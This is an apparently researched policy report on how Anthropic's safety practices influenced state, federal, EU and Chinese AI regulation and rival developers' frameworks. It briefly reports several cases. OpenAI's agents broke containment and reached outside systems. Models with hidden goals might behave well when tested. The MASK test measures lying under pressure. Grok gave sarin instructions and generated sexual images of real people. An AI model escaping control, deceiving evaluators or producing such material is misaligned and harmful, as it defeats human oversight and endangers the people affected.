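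Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53. City & State New York (2025) reports that legislators accepted what was essentially a rewrite based on that text, with a few changes to strengthen it. New York dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same deadline Anthropic had tried to extend in California. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the result, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

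In this case SB 53 lowered New York's standards. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose president had co-led California's expert group, welcomed the similarity of the two laws because it avoided conflicting state rules. That does benefit developers that operate in both states. But without SB 53 as a ready-made compromise, Hochul would have had to negotiate from the tougher New York text or veto it. Anthropic's influence here was mostly indirect, through its support for the California law. Given the opposition, Hochul would very likely have weakened the bill whatever Clark had said.

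### Illinois and the return of audits

In 2026 Illinois mandated annual independent safety audits of frontier AI, a requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July, and it takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws, but with the country's first audit mandate of this kind. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald.

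OpenAI's support for SB 315 is the best sign from these states that a rival moved towards Anthropic's position. OpenAI had earlier backed a different Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, later called that blanket support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315. Anthropic claims to have been the first AI company to back it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

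OpenAI may have wanted to avoid looking less responsible than Anthropic, which is how the race to the top is supposed to work. It also had an embarrassing position to repair, and the political mood had changed. CSIS notes that concern about frontier AI rose sharply in Washington after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April, because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. If the same concern helped SB 315 pass, Mythos may have done more for the bill than Anthropic's endorsement did. With so little opposition in the legislature, Illinois would probably have passed some version of the law without Anthropic, but the audits might have been easier to remove from the bill if both companies had fought them.

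The audits only partly address the complaint about self-written rules. Auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains, so a company whose framework requires little will have an easy audit.

Two California bills addressed who should set the standards and who should check them. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have the state register AI auditors and regulate their conduct. SB 813 resembles an idea developed by Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, in which governments choose the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out how to achieve them. Amodei's 2024 letter to Newsom also listed private regulators as an option.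 This is a possible link to Anthropic, but an academic paper is weak evidence that the company shaped the bill.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, called for a detailed code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and took comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply.

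The code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models, draws a good deal on company practice. Developers have to write a safety framework, divide risks into tiers and say what safeguards they will use at each tier. But CSIS found that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation, than any of the American state laws. European drafters therefore started from the companies' frameworks and went further than most companies had.

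OpenAI announced on 11 July that it would sign the code, ten days before Anthropic did. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, objecting to the rest of the code, especially its copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

The AI Act called for a code, so the EU would have produced one even if Anthropic had never existed, though it might have looked different because the drafters would have had fewer company frameworks to work from. The code also helped campaigners elsewhere. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, argued that companies that had voluntarily accepted the European rules could hardly call New York's impossible to follow. They named Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Anthropic,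 so their argument did not depend on Anthropic's example.

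## Influence on federal law in the United States

Congress could undo the state laws that Anthropic supported, because federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Some lawmakers tried to block state AI laws before there was a federal law to replace them.

### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large budget package. Amodei opposed the moratorium that June in a New York Times essay, arguing that it was too blunt for a technology changing so fast and that Congress should require developers to disclose how they test for serious risks. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then forced a vote on the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

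Amodei was arguing against his company's short-term interest, since the moratorium would have spared Anthropic from state rules too. But his essay is unlikely to have decided the outcome, given the margin of 98 votes. Broadband Breakfast attributes the result to arguments from worker and consumer advocates.

### Campaign money

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on elections, fought over AI rules in the 2026 midterms. Anthropic was a significant backer of Public First, which favours stronger safeguards. The other network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*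 (Stan, 2026).

Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. These success rates are not comparable, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

Both networks lost expensive races. Public First spent about $15 million, nearly a quarter of its total, on Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost his Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator who lost, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech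 a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs together and found that their side had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help. But it is hard to credit Anthropic's money with much of the wider result, since Democrats won heavily across the country and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

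The money may have had more effect on Anthropic's rivals. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI's employees. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to a report reprinted in thezvi. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The companies may have concluded only that they were wasting money, and these actions don't amount to adopting Anthropic's position. Still, Brockman's change of mind suggests that employees can restrain a company's political activity as well as its research.

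### Anthropic's June framework

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals mainly for Congress. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency" to binding regulation (Quartz, 2026).

The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted version, question the company and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

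Anthropic already did much of what the law would have required, so complying would have cost it less than it would have cost its rivals. This gives some support to the accusation of regulatory capture, but a race to the top is also supposed to end with one company's voluntary practice becoming a legal requirement for all.

Anthropic was less definite about stopping dangerous models. Under the strongest option it offered, a government agency could bar a developer from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases could restrict models already in use. A violation could be as simple as failing to complete a required evaluation. Under a weaker option, the agency could only ask a court to impose these measures.

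Two days later, the Trump administration stopped an Anthropic model without any such law. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. When Anthropic turned its framework into a bill, it had recently experienced what an unfriendly government could do to it.

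### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers its own bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The table compares the two bills. The FRONTIER Act column follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, and the Anthropic column draws on CNA, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and commentators who read the leaked text.

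| Provision | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Level of harm | Imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the danger | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or escape from control |
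| Role of a judge | Reviews the order after it takes effect | Must approve any suspension |
| Auditors | The government licenses them | They register with the government but need no licence |
| Rulemaking | Commerce sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days | Almost none |
| Pre-emption | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | Overrides state laws in the same areas, and apparently state powers to suspend models |

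If an evaluator concluded that a model could escape within days and do billions of dollars of damage, under either bill the evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could then stop the model immediately, without notice if there was no time to give any. This provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, but the model would stay off in the meantime.

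Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first. The delay might be short because, as Mowshowitz notes, the judge could issue a temporary order without warning the developer. The standard of proof matters more than the delay. Calvin, of Encode, objects that the department would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer.

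Auditors would also have different incentives. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government could license an auditor only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. The auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic's draft does not include such a licence, and it would let developers choose and pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

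### The argument over the draft

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called Anthropic's bill "astonishingly bad". Mowshowitz objected most to the timing. He argued in thezvi that the FRONTIER Act was already a compromise with a Republican Congress, and that the summer's incidents had since strengthened the case for regulation. He saw no reason for a company founded on safety to offer a weaker bill just before an election that was likely to produce a more favourable Congress.

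Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic for proposing a bill at all, which he said was more than other frontier developers had done. He preferred its requirement for continuous auditing and its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, but thought it clearly weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also found it "kind of wild" that auditors would need no licence, because he expects unlicensed auditors to compete for business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

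Bullock also gave the best defence of the weaker powers, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse rulemaking and emergency orders. After the Pentagon dispute and the June suspension, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But that does not explain why states should lose the power to suspend models, since no state had treated Anthropic this way.

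Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft, saying it put the June framework into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He said some members of Congress would not support a safety law without pre-emption, and that Anthropic's version preserved state laws on child protection, whistleblowing and liability. He also said it improved on the framework by letting a court halt a developer's internal use of a model, a change that even Mowshowitz called a big improvement.

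Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the harm threshold from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz thinks the Hugging Face attack shows the threshold is too high, because the attack killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. This objection is stronger for shutdowns than for reporting, because according to Cimino, the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did.

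The most awkward evidence against the draft is Anthropic's own June framework, which contains the sentence "Absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* treats the draft as contradicting this. Strictly, the draft does so only if the proposed federal law is weak, and the framework did list a court-only power to stop models among its options. But the framework also set a more precise condition, that Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". A bill that uses one of the weaker options cannot meet that condition. The framework had also suggested rating evaluators and assigning them at random, to stop companies from choosing lenient ones, while Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still thinking about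 how to prevent this.

After the criticism, Cimino promised that Anthropic would state more clearly that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut models down. This pressure to improve was useful, but it came from outside critics, whereas Anthropic's "race to the top" theory describes pressure from careful developers.

### OpenAI's call for national rules

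OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three months after Anthropic's framework, but this timing does not show that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal law on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's. Altman had also asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, before Anthropic had published any safety framework.

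The differences between the two June proposals are also evidence against copying. OpenAI wanted the government to evaluate every frontier model before release, whereas Anthropic relied mainly on independent evaluators. But under OpenAI's proposal, the government could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. Both companies were probably responding to events in Washington. The White House issued an executive order on AI in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint, and on 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released the draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act. That draft already included licensed auditors, so Obernolte and Trahan did not get the idea from Anthropic's framework.

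The evidence for indirect influence through the states is better. OpenAI did not endorse California's SB 53 in 2025, but its blueprint proposed writing SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws into federal law. The FRONTIER Act uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. Anthropic's support for SB 53 may have contributed a little to this influence, though OpenAI had another reason to favor a federal law, since its plan would then override state laws.

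Khan warns that such a plan could pre-empt state laws before the federal system works, because there is no agreed way to measure dangers such as loss of control. The FRONTIER Act could leave a similar gap because it would give developers at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. If pre-emption took effect immediately, states could be unable to add protections before the federal ones were in force.

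### The bills in December 2026

By the start of December, Congress had passed neither bill. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte also hoped that the House would pass a bill dating from the summer, and would do so before the new Congress met on 3 January. That bill would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year for three years. This funding matches the broader draft that he and Trahan released in June, not the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill was still an early, private draft when Baker Botts described it in November.

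*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was by then rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. These changes would make it considerably stronger than Anthropic's October draft.

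Other members of Congress wanted to go further than either company. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain serious incidents. Its Democratic sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before January. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes both incidents during structured testing and models that developers have not offered to others, so it might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

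From January, Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 seats in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

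## How far the norms reached xAI, Meta, Mistral and Chinese developers

Congress remains undecided, so no federal law requires a reluctant American company to match Anthropic's precautions, and Anthropic has even less influence over companies in France or China. In April 2025, Steven Adler warned in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* against relying on a race to the top, arguing that frontier AI also needs minimum safety practices that "lift up the floor". A race to the top may improve several companies and still fail if one capable developer stays outside it, which is often called the adoption problem.

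Careful companies can do a good deal to prevent accidents even if one developer doesn't join them, but very little to prevent deliberate misuse. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and each model blocks half of all attempts to get help with a weapon. If three of the developers improve their models to block 99% of attempts, the average rises from 50% to about 87%, but an attacker who can choose between the models will use the fourth and succeed as often as before. Now suppose each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, which makes the chance that at least one escapes about 4%. If three developers cut their own risk to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 1.3%.

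### xAI's changing framework

xAI, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX has since bought and renamed SpaceXAI, met the Paris deadline with a draft. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) covered only "future models not currently in development", so it set no limits on the Grok models that xAI already had. xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six. It has revised the document twice more since then.

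| Version | What was happening | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | Paris summit | Sample limits on test scores, for future models only |
| August 2025 | Criticism of Grok 4's release | First final version, with two numerical conditions for release |
| December 2025 | SB 53 about to take effect | California's definition of a catastrophe replaced xAI's own |
| June 2026 | European compliance deadlines approaching | EU risk categories added, numerical conditions gone |

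Under the August 2025 version (xAI, 2025), xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on the MASK test. This test compares what a model says when asked directly with what it says under pressure. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it tells the tourist yes but says no when asked directly.

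A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argues that meeting these conditions is almost no evidence of safety. A model with hidden goals might behave well whenever it noticed a test. Lying at a user's request is also a different fault from pursuing its own goals. The limit on biology and chemistry questions ignores users who keep rewording a question. If every rewording had an independent one-in-20 chance of getting an answer, a user would have better than even odds of getting one within 14 attempts.

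xAI broke the MASK limit the week after publishing it. It released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use this model as a general assistant, but its framework made no exception for programming models.

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a company for breaking its own framework in this way. The version of xAI's framework that took effect that June contains no numerical limits (xAI, 2026). xAI may have dropped them simply because it was rewriting the document to follow the EU's code of practice, but a regulator would now find it harder to show that xAI had broken its framework.

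The June version is stronger in other ways. xAI promises to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. METR had found no condition in the earlier framework for halting development. xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and has added large-scale manipulation to the dangers it considers. It took much of this from the EU's code, whose safety chapter it had signed.

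Some of Anthropic's influence is visible too. xAI credits Anthropic with introducing the test xAI uses for flattery. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety results, but its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows that it was publishing them the following April. Still, the two most recent framework rewrites follow the wording of laws and codes far more closely than the wording of any competitor's framework.

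### What xAI did with Grok

According to AI Lab Watch, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out in July 2025. xAI said in August that it had added some, but about a week later the model still gave detailed instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent, when asked. It stopped soon afterwards. xAI also removed a reference to the UK AI Security Institute from its report on Grok 4 without announcing the change, but kept the claim that outside testing had found the model less capable at hacking than a human professional.

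xAI had very few people to work on these problems. heise online's *Media report*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, says that its safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, compared with several dozen at competitors such as OpenAI. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. That is roughly 30 to 40 million users for each member of the safety team.

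In late 2025 and early 2026, people on Musk's social network X used Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. xAI's framework covers catastrophes, not abuse of this kind, so the scandal did not breach it. But the version published on 30 December 2025 described Grok's presence on X as a safety advantage, because xAI could watch how the public used it and respond rapidly. X announced restrictions about two weeks later, after a regulator had intervened.

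Customers had given xAI a reason not to act sooner. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that the company embraced sexualised material to grow and ignored internal warnings. The Independent noted that Grok had reached sixth place among free apps on Apple's US chart, up sharply since December. Anthropic's app reached the top of the same chart weeks later, after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, so consumers seem willing to reward restraint too.

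Some employees did object. A source with knowledge of xAI told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that at a meeting shortly before the scandal Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around then, three members of the safety team, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety efforts, also left in February, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk attributed some of the departures that winter to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* quotes a former employee who said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at xAI and that Musk regarded safeguards as censorship.

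Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that another former engineer, Devin Kim, is suing xAI. He claims that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety problems. No court has tested his account yet. Employees can push a company towards caution only if its leaders want to keep them, and the people at xAI who cared most about safety seem mostly to have left.

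Regulators had more success. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 (Ofcom 2026), and within three days X said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people. X said the restriction applied only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*). Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million (about $24 million) or 10% of its worldwide revenue, while California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

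A gap in British law meant Ofcom had no power to investigate image generation in the separate Grok app. xAI restricted the app anyway after Ofcom contacted it, and later blocked pornographic images and sexually explicit chatbot conversations for users in Britain. But The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

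Other legal pressure was slower. X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. The European Commission was still investigating in December 2026, when a new EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

SpaceX warned investors in its share prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive AI imagery, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* adds that the company listed Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode among the risks. Companies routinely list such risks, so this is weak evidence that investors changed anything.

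### Meta after Llama

Meta published a finished framework in the same month that xAI published its draft, but was less open in other ways. In December, Kulp (2025) reported in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that Meta was the only one of five American developers that did not answer a safety survey from the Future of Life Institute.

Meta's policies have since become more detailed. Its first framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, notes that Meta now also has provisions on losing control of a model and pays outsiders who find flaws related to catastrophic risks. Meta kept the framework when it moved from its Llama models to a new line, which began with Muse Spark in April.

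Meta's conduct is harder to assess. The institute's reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta follows its framework.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is potentially the strongest evidence of restraint at Meta, because a delay can lose a company customers and revenue. But Zuckerberg mentioned it while playing down the need for an industry-wide slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful enough already. Meta had also reported misbehaviour by its own models during tests that summer, and could have delayed the model for that reason alone, regardless of what Anthropic or OpenAI did.

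Legal deadlines probably explain much of the improvement in Meta's documents. The institute points out that Meta, xAI and the three leading developers all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the AI Act still applies to it, as does SB 53.

### The same example, opposite results

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Both companies had been able to read Anthropic's first framework since 2023, faced the Paris deadline and then California's law, and competed with Anthropic for researchers and customers. These shared influences cannot explain why the companies moved in opposite directions. Existing frameworks may have made improvement easier for Meta, which could adapt them instead of inventing its own, but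 xAI could have adapted them too.

Public positions would have been a poor guide to which company would improve. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, while Meta refused. Musk had warned about AI for years and supported California's SB 1047, which Meta opposed. The companies' staffing, ownership and business incentives more likely explain the difference. xAI had a tiny safety team, an owner who disliked restrictions, and a plan to win users with a more permissive product. Meta is much larger and sells advertising to brands that dislike scandal, so it presumably saw more to lose.

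The comparison is rough because a company's rank depends partly on how the others do. The reviewers also consider present-day harms, so the image scandal may account for much of xAI's fall. The evidence also predates xAI's latest framework and Zuckerberg's announcement. Even so, xAI's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rival's good example puts pressure on every company. The example seems to help companies that already want to improve or that a law is forcing to improve.

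### Mistral

The French company Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but the institute had found none by June 2026. It ranked Mistral last of nine companies. The institute's reviewers said that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismiss them, and that the company's models do poorly on safety tests.

Mistral has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a safety framework for the most advanced models, but it has not made a framework public. It could still be in good standing with the code. It may have shown a framework only to regulators, or it may believe that its models fall below the level at which the requirement applies.

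The usual pressures seem to have had little effect on Mistral. It had Anthropic's example to follow for nearly three years, and there was no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise. Mistral's leaders also have less reason to fear looking irresponsible if they think the danger is exaggerated. European law is the most likely to change Mistral's behavior, because it applies regardless of what the company's leaders think. Weak safeguards at Mistral matter less than at xAI as long as Mistral's models are less capable, since an attacker gains little by choosing a weaker model.

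### China's rules and voluntary commitments

Before Anthropic published its first framework, Chinese developers already had a legal duty to assess public chatbots. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company whose AI service could influence public opinion must register the model with regulators and pass a security assessment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company has to show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is adequately reliable. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk to test for. The standard is only a recommendation, but it gives companies detailed criteria for passing the assessment.

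This makes Western-style frameworks a poor measure, on their own, of what Chinese companies do. In July 2025, xAI had published a draft framework but was still able to launch Grok 4 with no meaningful safeguards. DeepSeek had published no framework, but it could not lawfully offer a public chatbot in China without an assessment.

The Chinese assessments do not fill the gap either. Zhang and colleagues find that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Chinese authorities have begun to take the larger dangers seriously. In February 2025 they listed AI incidents in the national emergency plan alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and official guidance now mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.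 But this guidance is not binding, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to test for catastrophic risks and keep safety frameworks.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu and ByteDance, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks. In July 2025, five more companies signed an updated version, which also asked signatories to examine how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". The state's involvement probably made the commitments harder to decline than an appeal from a foreign competitor would have been. But they do not require a company to say in advance which abilities would make it stop.

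The closest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's original idea came from two organizations outside these companies, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. In July 2025 they published a framework for any developer to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line concerns making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Developers would check for this partly with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test about dangerous biology that xAI has also used.

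The framework resembles Western ones closely enough that it probably drew on them. That November, a government-affiliated institute referred to European, British and company risk frameworks in a report on its tests of 15 programming models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, two of which it rated as high risk. The report is evidence that Western ideas reached Chinese researchers and officials, but not that those ideas came from Anthropic in particular or that a Chinese company changed a release because of them.

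### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

None of these three companies had published its own framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety, though the three companies differ in their practices.

DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, two of the dangers that worried Western developers early on. The tests may have made DeepSeek more careful, but it did not publish the results, so competitors cannot try to match them and outsiders cannot check them.

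Alibaba has disclosed more than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and its models did better on safety tests than the reviewers expected. It divides safety work between its Qwen team and its security staff. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is more open overall than its Chinese peers. It has built some safety research into its products and has some systems for responding to incidents. The reviewers criticised both companies for "complete passivity" in leaving the most serious risks to the government.

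Anthropic has few ways to put pressure on Chinese developers. It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled businesses, so those customers cannot switch to Claude for its safeguards. Researchers in Beijing or Hangzhou are also less likely than researchers at OpenAI to leave for a job in San Francisco. Chinese developers can still read what Anthropic publishes, as Alibaba's work on interpretability shows, but this influences them less than losing staff or sales would.

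Chinese developers would also have to give up more to follow some Western practices. Anthropic can respond to a dangerous ability by adding filters and securing the model's weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released the weights of many of their models, so they might have to abandon that way of distributing their products and keep a dangerous model private.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, promised to publish a safety framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. More than two years later, it had still not done so. According to Anthropic, its GLM-5.3 model is nearly as good at hacking as the Mythos models that Anthropic held back.

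## What safety scorecards show about convergence

Several outside groups grade AI developers on safety, which allows comparisons across the industry. If the race to the top is working, the grades should converge upward, with the average rising and the laggards improving faster than the leader.

Upward convergence means that the average score rises while the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrinks. Suppose three companies score 3, 2 and 1, so the average is 2 and the gap is 2. If they score 3.2, 2.6 and 2 a year later, the average has risen to 2.6 and the gap has fallen to 1.2, which is upward convergence. If they score 2.4, 2 and 1.6 instead, the gap has fallen to 0.8, but the average is still 2 because the leader's score fell by as much as the laggard's rose. If they score 3.8, 2.4 and 1, the average has risen to 2.4, but the gap has grown to 2.8 because the leader improved and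 the laggard did not.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has had four editions since December 2024, is the most useful series for tracking convergence. The institute wants the index to put "reputational pressure" on companies, so it is trying to cause a race to the top as well as measure one.

For each edition, the institute collects evidence from company documents, research, news reports and benchmark results, and sends the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each domain has several indicators, such as whether a company runs trials to measure how much its models help people cause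 harm. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator.

The institute converts letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. It rounds down when converting the result back to a letter, so anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7 is a C+.

The table lists every edition up to July 2026's, the latest that the Future of Life Institute had listed by the start of December. It gives only letter grades for the 2024 edition, and most of these grades appear in United Nations University's *AI safety alert*.

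| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
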